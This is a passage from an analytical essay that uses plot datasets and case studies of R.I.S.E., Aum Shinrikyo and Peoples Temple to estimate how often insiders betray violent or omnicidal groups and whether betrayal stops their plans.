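*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans from 1987 to 2010. Of the 89 domestic plots that the authorities thwarted, 66 came to light at least partly through informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Many of the people who talked had never been part of the plot, so this figure is weaker evidence that plotters betray one another than it first appears.

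Six men who planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, for example, took a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop in January 2006 to have it copied. An employee watching it saw men firing what he thought were automatic rifles, talked it over with his family that night and reported it the next day. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests.

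These routes are a little easier to tell apart in the Strom data. Twelve of the 68 foiled plots first came to light through an unsolicited tip about a specific plot, a category that combines tips from disaffected members with those from friends, relatives and strangers. Another twelve came to light because a plotter tried to recruit someone who was already an informant or undercover agent, and six more because police investigated robberies, thefts or similar crimes that plotters had committed along the way. A larger group probably does more recruiting and needs more money, so it can be easier to catch even if all its members are loyal.

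START lists tips from the community as the main reason for foiling 13 plots and tips from family for three. Government surveillance and informants were far more common reasons. None of these counts measures how many members changed their minds and informed, which is needed to estimate *h*.

Members who merely withdraw are easier to find, though few are on record. Dahl knew of nine plots that the plotters themselves had called off. He includes the case of Saajid Badat, who was supposed to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb at the same time as Richard Reid but backed out. Badat's withdrawal did not stop Reid, and the people on Reid's flight were spared only because his bomb did not explode.

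Authorities can also fail to follow up on warnings. Japanese police were slow to act on those about Aum Shinrikyo. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 plots that reached execution, and in 4 of those 7 the authorities had not fully pursued the clues. Before the attempted bombing of an American airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the bomber's father told US officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. They opened a file but did not put the son on the main screening list because the information was not specific enough.

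The real *q* could be much lower than the estimate of about 0.9 that these figures give. The authorities stopped 68 of the 75 plots that had a known clue, but many of the clues came from police work rather than betrayal, and the data leave out every ignored warning about a plot that later fizzled out.

### The plots nobody discovered

Attacks that kill people seldom escape notice, so the plots missing from these data are nearly all failures. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret and plots that ended on their own. If 100 more plots had failed in those years without being recorded, the true share carried out would be about 10 percent instead of 21 percent.

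Leaving out abandoned plots probably also distorts the comparison between individuals and groups. When a group gives up its plan, several people know what it intended, but someone who was planning alone may leave no witness. If abandoned solo plots are more likely to go unrecorded, lone attackers look more successful than they are.

Other features of the data make plots look easier to stop. Dahl studied only failed plots, so, as he admits, he can't tell whether informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. Some foiled plots might never have become attacks. In the START data, the authorities knew of 12 plots from when the would-be attackers first expressed their intentions but let them run until the final step, mostly with undercover officers supplying fake weapons. Strom and colleagues also left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, because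 these were a low priority for police and got little press coverage. The authorities had foiled none of them, which suggests that secret cells can hold together when nobody is looking very hard for them.

### How long groups last

Betrayal seems to be less dangerous to an organisation than to a plot. If every member of a group of 10,000 had a 5 percent chance of informing each year, the group would produce more than one informer a day. Yet *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study by the research organisation RAND of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, found that larger groups tended to last longer, and that those with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time.

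A guerrilla army can survive an informer who gives away an ambush or a safe house, because the army's existence is no secret. Al-Qaeda had about 400 men under arms on September 11, 2001, according to The Soufan Center's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026), and its offshoots and affiliates are still active 25 years later. Survival may also explain size, since a group that lasts has more time to grow.

By the end of the period, 268 of the 648 groups had ended and their members had mostly given up terrorism. Jones and Libicki attribute 43 percent of these endings to a move into politics, 40 percent to police and intelligence work, 10 percent to victory and 7 percent to military force. They assigned each group one main cause, so a group that collapsed after a member informed on it would normally appear under policing. Another 136 groups splintered, and their members joined rival organisations or founded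 new ones. The percentages exclude these groups because their members kept fighting, but splintered groups make up a third of all the groups that disappeared and are the clearest cases of failed cohesion. Suttmoeller, Chermak and Freilich (2016) also report in *Only the Bad Die Young* that factional splits affected whether established far-right groups survived.

*Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips 2017) found first-year failure rates of between 25 and 74 percent in eight global data sets, with an average of 52. The paper tested a claim that the political scientist David Rapoport made in 1992 and dozens of scholars repeated, that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year". The three data sets with the lowest rates also contained relatively few groups, and Phillips suspects that small, short-lived groups are the easiest to overlook. Without those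 three, the average is 68 percent. But the larger data sets may count a cell or an alias as a separate group.

Even the 74 percent figure is weak evidence that such groups are harmless. It comes from the Global Terrorism Database, which includes attempted and completed attacks but omits plots that the authorities foiled earlier. Every group in that count had therefore attempted an attack before it disappeared.

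## R.I.S.E., Chicago 1972: an extinction plot reported by its recruits

On 18 January 1972, Chicago police arrested two college students, Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, who were planning to kill most of the human race. The two had founded a group called R.I.S.E. for this purpose about two months earlier, and two of its newest members had just reported the plan to the police.

The fullest account used here comes from *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century that draws on newspaper reports and court records. The case supports the protective view better than almost any other because the aim was openly omnicidal, the founders wanted recruits, and recruits revealed the plot before anyone was harmed.

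### Two students and a manifesto

Schwandner wrote a six-page manifesto and kept it in a binder in his apartment. According to a case study that Koerner (2013) quotes in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E.*, it argued that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that the environment could be saved only if everyone died except a few people who would live in harmony with nature. Schwandner planned to recruit members who would each choose a mate of the opposite sex, until R.I.S.E. had eight couples who could repopulate the Earth. A police informant remembered that the R in the name stood for Reconstruction, the S for Society and the E for Extermination, but had forgotten the I.

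The prosecutor described a different ideology. In the N.Z. Press Association's *Poison plot alleged*, a report from the day after the arrests, state's attorney Edward Hanrahan said that the survivors were to form the basis of "a new master race". He also called R.I.S.E. a white racist organisation, whereas Carus calls it "quasi-Green" and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe it as a radical environmental group. The parts of the manifesto that Koerner quotes are about the environment and do not mention race. Schwandner could have held both sets of beliefs, and in both accounts a chosen few would survive.

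Pera seems to have been the one with access to laboratories. He was a C student who had dropped every course except biology, which let him use a laboratory at his college. He also volunteered at a hospital laboratory, saying he wanted to learn more biology, but staff found him growing cultures unrelated to the hospital's research. They destroyed the cultures and made him leave, though Carus mentions no report to the police.

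Schwandner was no more discreet. The Chicago police arrested him for theft in September 1971, for sexual delinquency in November and for burglary on 13 January 1972, three days before they learned of the plot.

### The recruits who went to the police

The police believed that Schwandner and Pera had only begun recruiting and had seven or eight members. On 16 January, two of the new recruits reported them, apparently because the plan alarmed them. By then, each recruit had received two injections meant to protect them from the disease R.I.S.E. planned to spread, and was due to have a third.

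The police immediately put a heavy guard on the city's two main water treatment plants and began searching for the two founders. They found them at Schwandner's home two days later. Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit murder.

It isn't clear when the recruits learned what the injections were for. If they knew from the start, they went along with a plan for mass murder for some time before reporting it. If the founders were vague at first, the recruits may have gone to the police almost as soon as they understood. The first possibility is less reassuring, because a faster plot might have been carried out before they decided to report it.

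The two recruits' decision to inform is surprising, because a doctrine of chosen survivors gives members a selfish reason to keep quiet. Both had been offered a place among the survivors and had taken most of the injections. They may have doubted that the injections would work, feared prison, or been horrified at the thought of everyone else dying.

R.I.S.E. had little else to hold its recruits. The group was two months old, run by teenagers, and offered none of the services that bind members in Berman and Laitin's club model.

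The case is therefore better evidence that omnicidal groups struggle to recruit than that they break down from within. The two people who balked were newcomers, and Carus mentions no informants among the other members. The founders fled the country together after their arrest, but two men facing the same charge have good reason to do that whether or not they still believe in their cause.

### Flight to Cuba

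A court lowered bail from $250,000 to $50,000 for Pera and $40,000 for Schwandner. Both men skipped bail in March 1972, according to the Chicago Sun-Times report *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978). They flew from Jamaica to Cuba in a small plane. Carus cites an FBI statement that they hired it, while Petaque and Braden say they reportedly hijacked it. Pera later said they parted as soon as they arrived.

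Pera returned to Chicago and gave himself up, in late 1974 according to Carus and in January 1975 according to the newspaper. He pleaded not guilty, then made a deal with prosecutors and received five years' probation in June 1975. His probation apparently ended early, in February 1977, after his lawyer asked the court to terminate it.

Cuba had meanwhile imprisoned Schwandner. Carus reports a six-year sentence for "counterrevolutionary activities", but Cuban officials told Pera that the charge was attempted murder. Carus did not know what happened to Schwandner after that.

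The newspaper report suggests that Schwandner died in prison in 1974. In March 1978, Cuba expelled six hijackers, and FBI agents questioned them about conditions there. One of them, Garland Grant, said he had seen the drunken director of La Cabaña prison beat an inmate's head against a steel gate. A guard and other prisoners told Grant the next day that the man was dead. Grant had known him as Allan Switzer, but federal authorities seemed almost certain that he was Schwandner.

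### Whether the plan would have failed anyway

The police thought that Schwandner and Pera were "within a few days" of an attack. Carus writes that R.I.S.E. was "on the verge" of carrying one out, yet he also concludes that the people in his survey who wanted to cause mass casualties lacked the ability to do so. Both can be true, because the two students could have been very close to attempting an attack without being able to cause mass casualties.

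Other accounts differ in much the same way. *Tuesday January 18, 1972* (1972), a summary of that day's news, reports that Mayor Richard Daley assured Chicago that its water was safe. Koerner notes that the press generally portrayed the pair as incompetent fools, whereas the case study he quotes says they had material that could have done grave damage. Laboratory tests apparently confirmed that they had dangerous bacteria but ruled out another agent that investigators had initially feared.

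An attack would probably have achieved little. Tucker (2000), in *Toxic Terror*, describes serious technical obstacles to causing mass casualties with biological weapons, and argues that routine protections against natural disease would probably work about as well against a deliberate release. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and ample money, but its biological attacks still failed.

The students could still have done harm. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, an Oregon religious sect, deliberately made an estimated 751 people ill, about 45 of whom needed hospital treatment. Nobody died, and the sect wanted only to keep local people from voting in an election, but the episode shows that a group with modest skills can hurt many people.

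The recruits may therefore have prevented an outbreak in Chicago, perhaps a deadly one. They almost certainly did not prevent human extinction, because nothing suggests that Pera and Schwandner could have killed most of the people in one city, let alone the world.

Early betrayal also deprives a group of time to improve. Carus expects that groups without outside help would need a long time to become capable of mass killing, and that their first attacks would probably be small. Someone who informs at the start also keeps the group from learning from its failures.

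### Whether the plot needed recruits at all

Pera and Schwandner had obtained their bacteria and found places to keep them while R.I.S.E. was still tiny. Carus's figures suggest that most members may have had no part in that work. He measured a group's size by the number of people who helped to plan an attack or to produce or distribute the agent. He found only three confirmed groups with five or more such people, and all three attempted an attack. R.I.S.E. never attempted one, so he must have counted it as a group of either two to four or unknown size. The estimate of seven or eight members probably includes people whose main role was to survive the attack.

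The founders needed those people because their doctrine called for a new human race, which required couples. The couples needed protection, and someone eventually had to tell them what they were being protected from. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that the doctrine also limited the kinds of attack R.I.S.E. could consider, since its members would need a habitable planet afterwards.

Two people who wanted no survivors could have acted without recruits, and a more careful pair who wanted companions could have waited until after the attack to look for them. Either pair would have avoided the disclosure that ruined R.I.S.E. The authorities would then have had to rely on one partner turning on the other or an outsider noticing something. Hospital staff did notice something in the R.I.S.E. case, but their discovery did not lead to the arrests.

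A pair like that would still have faced the technical obstacles. The obvious remedy would be to recruit an expert, but an expert would be better able than most recruits to recognise what the work was for. Schwandner and Pera could probably have attempted a local attack alone, but to kill on the scale the manifesto called for, they would have needed help from people with strong reasons to report them.

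### How much one case can prove

Cases like this are extremely rare. Carus researched 269 alleged incidents in which terrorists, criminals or governments used biological agents or took an interest in them. He could confirm 180 that did not involve governments, and terrorists were responsible for only 27 of those. Terrorist groups apparently acquired an agent in just eight cases, and in five they used it or tried to. Carus names two groups in his text that clearly wanted to commit mass murder, R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo, but his table of motives lists four terrorist cases with that motive.

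So few cases exist that almost none can be compared with R.I.S.E. The ideal comparison would be a similar plot by someone who recruited nobody, but Carus attributes none of the 27 terrorist cases to a person acting alone. In 19 of them, he could not establish how many people took part.

Two of R.I.S.E.'s seven or eight members informed on it in two months, a far higher rate than the 5 percent a year used earlier to illustrate the odds of betrayal. But the group became famous because its recruits talked, so it can't be used to estimate how often recruits talk.

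Some details are uncertain too. Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that the historical record has many gaps and that some supposed attacks never happened or rest on poor evidence. The evidence for R.I.S.E. is stronger, because Pera pleaded guilty. But his plea and Schwandner's flight meant that no trial tested police claims about the group's size or how soon it would have acted.

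The biggest limitation is how new and weak the group was. Its recruits had given up very little to join, and they could walk into a police station two months after it was founded. Their decision is weak evidence of what people would do after years in a sect that controlled their homes, money and contact with outsiders.

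## Aum Shinrikyo: a small inner circle that held until the arrests

Unlike R.I.S.E., Aum Shinrikyo had years to bind its members to the group. On 20 March 1995, five members released nerve gas on Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people (older accounts give 12 or 13) and injuring thousands. By then the group's leaders had been committing murder for six years. Roughly a dozen people carried out its assassinations and gas attacks, and only one of them is known to have informed the police beforehand.

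Much of the evidence about this inner circle comes from its own members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders, several of whom were on death row. Men in that position have a reason to say that they only followed orders, but Danzig and colleagues interviewed them long after their trials and found that they often spoke frankly about their own guilt.

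### From yoga school to Armageddon

Aum began in February 1984 as a Tokyo yoga school run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially sighted acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. It had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Only a minority became monks and nuns, who broke off contact with family and friends and gave the group everything they owned. Their number rose from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989.

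In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only Aum's members would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. Danzig and colleagues date the first change to August 1988, when Aum opened a commune near Mount Fuji. Asahara had said that stopping Armageddon would take 30,000 monks and nuns, but at the end of 1988 he had 117.

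Bleek thinks an election set off the last change. In February 1990, Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament and spent about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. But according to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara had already decided in 1989 to hasten Armageddon and treated the election as a test, in which defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead. His followers had also murdered four people before the vote. So the defeat can't have made Aum violent, though it may have led the group to widen its targets from particular enemies to the general public.

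Others doubt there was much of a plan. Shoko Egawa, who had reported on the group since before its crimes were widely known, attributed those crimes to Asahara's impulses in The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003). Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, told Danzig's team that everything depended on Asahara's mood.

Aum did not have to recruit people who wanted mass death. Hideo Murai, a physicist who later ran much of the weapons work, joined after reading the group's publications on yoga and psychic powers. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who handled its land and purchasing, joined in 1986 after reading one of Asahara's books. Both men were senior figures before the killing began.

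### One crime leading to the next

The Aum leadership's first crime was covering up an accidental death. In late September 1988, a follower named Terayuki Majima drowned during ritual training. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and news of the death would have hurt its chances. Asahara called his senior followers together, told them that publicity would halt the group's progress, and asked what they thought. His wife suggested keeping quiet if they could hide the death completely. Two others agreed and nobody objected, so they burned the body and scattered the ashes in a lake.

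Majima's close friend Shuji Taguchi had seen him die and knew about the cover-up. In February 1989, Taguchi decided to leave. Asahara tied him up, locked him in a container and sent five senior men to find out whether he still meant to go. He did, and they strangled him on Asahara's orders.

One of the five, Toshihiro Ouchi, later testified that Asahara always used several people for a crime. They watched one another, and anyone with qualms assumed that somebody else would speak up. Each man could take the others' silence for agreement, a misreading that is also central to Kuran's preference falsification.

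Asahara gave the religious justification afterwards. In a sermon that April, he taught that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, because death saves the victim from a worse rebirth.

In November 1989, six men broke into the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of Aum members, and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara told them that they had done the family a kindness. A few days later he summoned them again. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but an aide read out the relevant criminal law, and the men learned that the penalty was death.

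The clubs that Berman and Laitin describe keep members loyal mainly by making membership more valuable. In Aum, shared crimes also made betrayal less attractive, because anyone who informed about the murders would have to admit to taking part. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the killers, surrendered in 1995 and pleaded guilty, and Japan still hanged him in 2018. Bleek adds that the smaller crimes seem to have weakened members' inhibitions about larger ones.

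But guilt also drove people away, so Asahara could not rely on it alone to keep members loyal. Taguchi decided to leave after the cover-up of one death, and Okazaki fled within months of the Sakamoto murders. Nakagawa, who had been a monk for less than three months when he took part in those murders, became nervous and depressed.

### Isolation, fear and ignorance

When Murai reported Nakagawa's condition, Asahara ordered Nakagawa into a cell barely big enough to lie down in. He spent a month there with a video of Asahara's sermons playing day and night, and saw only the two people who brought his food. He told Danzig and colleagues that he came out mentally stable and trusting Asahara. When they asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he answered, "Unfortunately, no." When another of the killers, Satoru Hashimoto, was distraught, Asahara took him in his arms.

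Many ordinary followers went through something similar. Egawa described long ascetic training with too little food or sleep, solitary confinement with recorded sermons played at high volume, and rituals in which followers took LSD and then meditated before a photograph of Asahara. In the end, she said, they dismissed their own misgivings with the thought, "This is training to rid me of doubt." Followers who thought this way saw even well-founded doubts as a reason to train harder rather than leave.

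Drugs probably mattered less to the inner circle than the other methods. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports strong evidence that Aum used drugs in recruitment and indoctrination. But according to Danzig and colleagues, Murai did not set up the laboratory that made them until November 1992, three years after the Sakamoto murders. By then the men who committed those murders were thoroughly implicated.

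Others stayed because they had nowhere to go or were afraid. In 1994, Toru Nakamura asked Asahara to let him and his girlfriend, who was also a member, leave the group after he learned that she would have to sleep with Asahara. Asahara agreed on condition that Nakamura undergo training in hot water. Followers forced him into water at 50 degrees Celsius, and he died of his burns. A friend of Nakamura's testified about the case, and Egawa said such experiences made others fear the same fate. Police found that at least 40 members had died or disappeared since the 1980s, in addition to the 27 murders for which prosecutors charged Asahara.

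Most members had no secret to betray. The Senate staff believed that the inner circle knew the group's true nature and that tens of thousands of others were innocent devotees. Followers who worked in the weapons facilities often didn't know what they were making, and about 100 people helped build or run the largest chemical plant. Those who suspected something could believe the work was defensive, because Asahara taught that Aum was under attack. Masami Tsuchiya, its most capable chemist, said that Murai first asked him to study nerve agents so that the group could detect them if an enemy used them. He ordered his equipment openly through an Aum company because, he said, he didn't think he was doing anything illegal. That claim may be self-serving, but a man trying to hide a crime would probably have been more careful.

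Asahara could protect his followers from an attack without telling them about it. In 1990, while the leaders were preparing to spray what they believed was a deadly toxin around Tokyo, he urged everyone who could to attend a three-day seminar on a distant southern island, saying they would escape a coming disaster there. About 1,000 people went, and many took vows there. The attacks failed, and nobody noticed them.

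### The map that Okazaki sent

Okazaki had helped burn Majima's body and kill Taguchi and the Sakamotos. The Japan Times' *The Asahara trial Okazaki tells of deals with guru police* (1997) reports his testimony about what he did next. After fleeing Aum, he decided to blackmail it and photographed a utility pole near where the killers had buried Sakamoto's son. In February 1990 he phoned Asahara and asked for living expenses, but Asahara refused. Okazaki then mailed the photograph, maps and a letter about the boy's body to the Kanagawa police and to Sakamoto's law office.

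Several days later Okazaki posted more letters, saying where the two other bodies were, and called Asahara again. Asahara asked how much he wanted, and Okazaki said 10 million yen, about $70,000 at the time. After Okazaki told him he already had 1.7 million, Asahara paid the remaining 8.3 million. Okazaki then went to a post office and stopped the second batch of letters. Danzig and colleagues give a different account of the money, in which Okazaki fled with $1.5 million and later demanded part of it in exchange for his silence.

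The police could not find the boy's body, even with the maps. They traced Okazaki in September 1990 and questioned him, but he told them that he had lied and that Aum was not involved. He said in court that the facts had been "too frightening". He went on meeting both investigators and members of Aum, partly to learn whether Aum planned to kill him.

Okazaki had betrayed the group, but he wanted money rather than justice, so Aum could pay him to stop. The Cato Institute chapter's argument about greedy confederates does not account for this possibility that someone willing to inform for money may also accept money to keep quiet. In December 1990 there was news that a lawyer would offer 20 million yen for information about Sakamoto, twice what Okazaki had asked Aum for, but he could hardly have collected it without risking a death sentence.

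The police had other reasons for not acting. One of the killers had dropped an Aum badge at the Sakamotos' home. Egawa told The Japan Times that people thought the clue was too obvious for the group to be responsible, and that the police may have thought so too, since they first looked in a completely different direction. In 1991 the Tokyo police investigated Aum's premises in the city after a tip about the murders, but stopped after two months because the crime had happened in Yokohama, outside their jurisdiction. Danzig and colleagues also mention the wide freedom Japan gave religious organisations and its divided police service.

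These reasons only partly excuse the failure. Okazaki's retraction didn't explain why he would have sent maps of a grave if his story was false, and investigators kept seeing him. The police found the three bodies only in September 1995, after arrested members revealed where they were.

If the inner circle had twelve members for six years, one betrayal works out at about 1.4 percent per person per year. At the 5 percent used earlier for illustration, a group of that size would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of avoiding betrayal for that long. One event is too few to estimate the true rate well, and Aum had killed at least one man who might have informed. The case is more useful as evidence about *q*, the chance that a betrayal stops the project, because the project went on for another five years after the police received a letter from one of the killers.

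### What the neighbours smelled

Most later warnings came from people outside the inner circle. Neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained in 1993 about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling nearby. The police collected samples but, according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

In June 1994, Aum released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against it. Eight people died. The police found weedkiller in one victim's home and focused their investigation on him. That autumn, anonymous letters blaming Aum began to circulate among journalists, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Reporters had reason to be cautious, since Aum had filed more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of gaining legal recognition.

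In November 1994, the police took soil from just outside Aum's complex near Mount Fuji and found chemical traces of nerve gas production. Newspapers reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. Danzig and colleagues explain that no Japanese law forbade making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute the group for it and needed to tie Aum to a specific murder, assault or kidnapping.

Aum gave the police grounds for a raid by pursuing people who had left the group. In December 1994 its members attacked an 83-year-old man who had sheltered five former followers, and murdered a man they suspected of informing for the police. In February 1995 they abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had escaped from the group, and he died while they held him. He had left a note saying that if he disappeared, Aum had taken him. A fingerprint linked a member to the kidnapping, and the police began to plan a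 raid.

Kariya's sister therefore did more to expose Aum by leaving than Okazaki did by writing to the police. Aum's leaders were so determined to get her back that they committed a crime in a Tokyo street. That crime seems to have brought down the group, rather than anything she may have revealed about its weapons.

### The raid and the subway attack

Aum learned of the raid in advance. Senate staff reviewed documents indicating that group members in Japan's armed forces had passed on the plan. The staff say that the police planned the raid for 20 March and postponed it because of the subway attack, while Danzig and colleagues say that the police had always planned it for 22 March. Both accounts give the same order of events. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned on 18 March that a raid was likely and ordered the attack that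 day, probably to cause chaos and prevent the raid.

The attackers chose lines that ran near police headquarters and struck just before the morning shift was due to arrive. Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara also wanted to fulfil his prophecy and create an opening to seize power. But the threat of exposure determined the timing, as fear of collapse did for Peoples Temple in 1978. The attack did not prevent the police from raiding Aum on 22 March.

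Leaving Aum alone might have led to more deaths. After the newspaper reports in January, the leaders ordered their followers to destroy the group's stock of nerve gas. Tsuchiya and others then had to make more in a couple of days from an ingredient that Nakagawa had hidden, and the result was about half as potent as the gas used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe that the attack would have killed many more people if Aum had kept its earlier stock.

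An unrelated investigation had disrupted the group in a similar way in 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. Police pressure thus delayed the work in 1990 and weakened the attack in 1995, but it also gave Asahara a reason to attack in March instead of later. The leak contributed as much to the subway deaths as the plan for a raid did, since a raid without warning might have caught the leaders with nothing ready to use.

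### Confessions without a loss of faith

Members of the inner circle disclosed its secrets within months after its leaders were arrested. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological weapons programme, told the police on the night of 15 May that Asahara was hiding between two floors of an Aum building, as a former officer recalls in Cult Education Institute's *30 years after sarin attack former police officer recalls arrest*. The police found Asahara the next morning. By the end of October, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could list reported confessions by Endo, Tsuchiya and Tomomitsu Niimi, who had been in charge of discipline.

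This does not prove that their loyalty had been shallow all along. Niimi declared his "absolute faith" in Asahara in court and never apologised. Members who were still free tried again to release poison gas in Tokyo on 30 April and 5 May, weeks after the first arrests. Five months after the subway attack, Aum had not lost a dramatic number of followers in Japan and was still recruiting.

After the arrests, the prisoners' comrades could no longer watch or punish them, and the police already had much of what the prisoners had been hiding. Okazaki also came forward that spring, saying that he wanted to destroy Aum and believed he was in danger. A group can therefore hold together until the arrests and fall apart soon afterwards without its members changing their beliefs. The confessions came too late to help prevent an attack.

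### Loyal people doing bad work

Aum had assets of about $1 billion, by one Japanese government estimate, and its members included scientists from leading universities. None of its repeated biological attacks is known to have harmed anyone, and its gas attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders wanted.

Danzig and Bleek both emphasise a lack of practical skill. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo had studied viruses, but his programme used bacteria. Bleek thinks that if Aum had solved one problem with its biological programme, several others would still have stopped it.

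Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the problems in Aum's nuclear and chemical efforts on unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. Members searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for an earthquake machine, and the group bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium. Asahara took ideas from television cartoons. "We all knew the sources," one member testified, and they thought his ideas were ridiculous but worked on them anyway.

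That testimony suggests obedience was part of the problem, and other episodes support this more directly. In December 1993 a member, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, warned Murai that a truck he had designed for a gas attack would catch fire. Murai ordered him to build it as planned. The truck caught fire during the attack, and Niimi nearly died of poisoning. The following April, Tsuchiya protested that a senior colleague's production method was worse than his own. Murai reprimanded him severely, and Tsuchiya concluded that his low rank left him no choice but to use the colleague's method.

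Both men spoke up rather than keep quiet out of devotion, and a superior who knew less overruled them. Rank in Aum depended on spiritual attainment and usefulness to Asahara, so the people with the most authority over the weapons were not those who understood them best. Endo kept his programme through years of failure because of his high rank, which he owed largely to his religious and fundraising achievements.

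Secrecy caused separate problems. Aum gave delicate jobs to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified, and it could not easily ask an outsider why an experiment had failed. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, others blamed the bacteria, and nobody could settle the matter. Fumihiro Joyu, one of the leaders, tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with experience of nerve gas production. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has cited Aum in warning that AI could fill such gaps in expertise.

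So the loyalty that prevented leaks also made the weapons less dangerous, but this protection is unreliable because one person can be both devoted and skilled, as Tsuchiya was. In 1991 his parents locked him in their house to keep him away from Aum. He escaped, joined as a monk and within two years was making nerve gas. He had little power in Aum, but his work was enough for the attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo.

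Devotion also kept the others working after failures that might have made a less committed group give up. When the first truck burned, they designed a better one and used it in Matsumoto. They never got their large chemical plant to produce nerve gas, but Nakagawa believed they would have managed it within a few more years.

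## Peoples Temple: defections that preceded mass death

On 18 November 1978, twenty-six people left Jonestown, a settlement the American church Peoples Temple had built in the jungle of Guyana. By the next morning 918 people were dead: 909 at the settlement, five at a nearby airstrip and four in the capital, Georgetown. As with Aum's subway attack, the killing came when the leaders believed outsiders were about to break up their community. At Jonestown, the outsiders had come because former members asked them to.

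### Insiders who became opponents

Jim Jones began preaching in Indianapolis in the 1950s and built a racially mixed, left-wing congregation. He moved it to California in 1965, where it ran homes for elderly people and foster children and its membership became mostly Black. He taught that nuclear war would destroy capitalism and that a chosen group of survivors would build a socialist Eden. Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, dates Jones's first mention of suicide to 1973, when he raised it as a possible response to the departure of eight young members. In 1976 Jones held the first suicide drill, to test the loyalty of his inner circle.

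Members who left later knew more about the Temple and could do it more damage. Al and Jeannie Mills left in 1975. Grace Stoen, the Temple's chief counsellor, left in July 1976, and her husband Tim, a lawyer and one of Jones's most trusted advisers, left in June 1977. They joined with members' worried parents to form the Concerned Relatives, which took its accusations to reporters, courts and federal agencies. In August 1977 the magazine *New West* published former members' allegations of sexual, financial and physical abuse. More than 1,000 members moved to Guyana that summer, before the settlement was ready.

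The most bitter dispute was over the Stoens' young son, John Victor, whom Jones regarded as his own child and refused to give up. In *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*, Blakey, who was on the Temple's financial staff, says her superiors sent her to offer Tim Stoen up to $10,000 for his silence, much as Asahara paid Okazaki, but she couldn't find him. In September 1977, when Grace Stoen's lawyer arrived in Guyana, Blakey and a colleague had orders to telephone a senior Guyanese official and threaten that everyone in Jonestown would commit suicide by 3:30 that afternoon unless his government stalled the custody case. A later radio message reported that the case had stalled and the threat had been called off.

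Fourteen months before the deaths, Jones was already using the residents as hostages, and as far as the Temple could tell, the tactic had worked.

### Blakey's warning

Blakey moved to Jonestown in December 1977 and found it full of armed guards. At least once a week, she wrote, sirens woke everyone for a "white night", an emergency meeting at which residents often heard that mercenaries had surrounded them. About fifty people with rifles went from cabin to cabin to make sure everyone came. On one of these nights the residents, including the children, lined up for a drink they believed was poisoned and drank it. Jones then told them that it had been a loyalty test and that they would soon have to die by their own hands.

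Blakey escaped in May 1978 with help from the US embassy in Georgetown. In a sworn statement to a vice consul on 12 May, she warned that poison was already at Jonestown and that there were plans to kill anyone who refused to take it (Blakey, 1978). In a longer affidavit, which she gave to the press in June, she urged the US government to protect the residents. The Temple issued a point-by-point denial, *Refutation of Blakey affidavit*, claiming that Jones encouraged disagreement and that nobody threatened defectors with death.

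The warning reached the right people but achieved very little. According to *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy*, a congressional staff report (Berdes, Spalatin and Smeeton, 1979), the embassy cabled Washington in June for permission to press Guyana to enforce its laws at Jonestown. The ambassador left Blakey's defection out of the cable because he feared breaking the Privacy Act. Officials in Washington saw nothing specific in the request and turned it down, and neither side pursued it.

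Embassy staff had also visited Jonestown, and none of the 75 residents one consul interviewed said they wanted to leave. But the embassy had given the Temple most of the names in advance, and Blakey wrote that members rehearsed their answers.

Her departure had more effect inside Jonestown, which held another white night on 13 May. The Jonestown Institute's *The Defection of Deborah Layton Blakey* mentions handwritten notes from the settlement that contain fantasies of killing her. The affidavit also helped persuade Leo Ryan, a California congressman, to visit the settlement himself.
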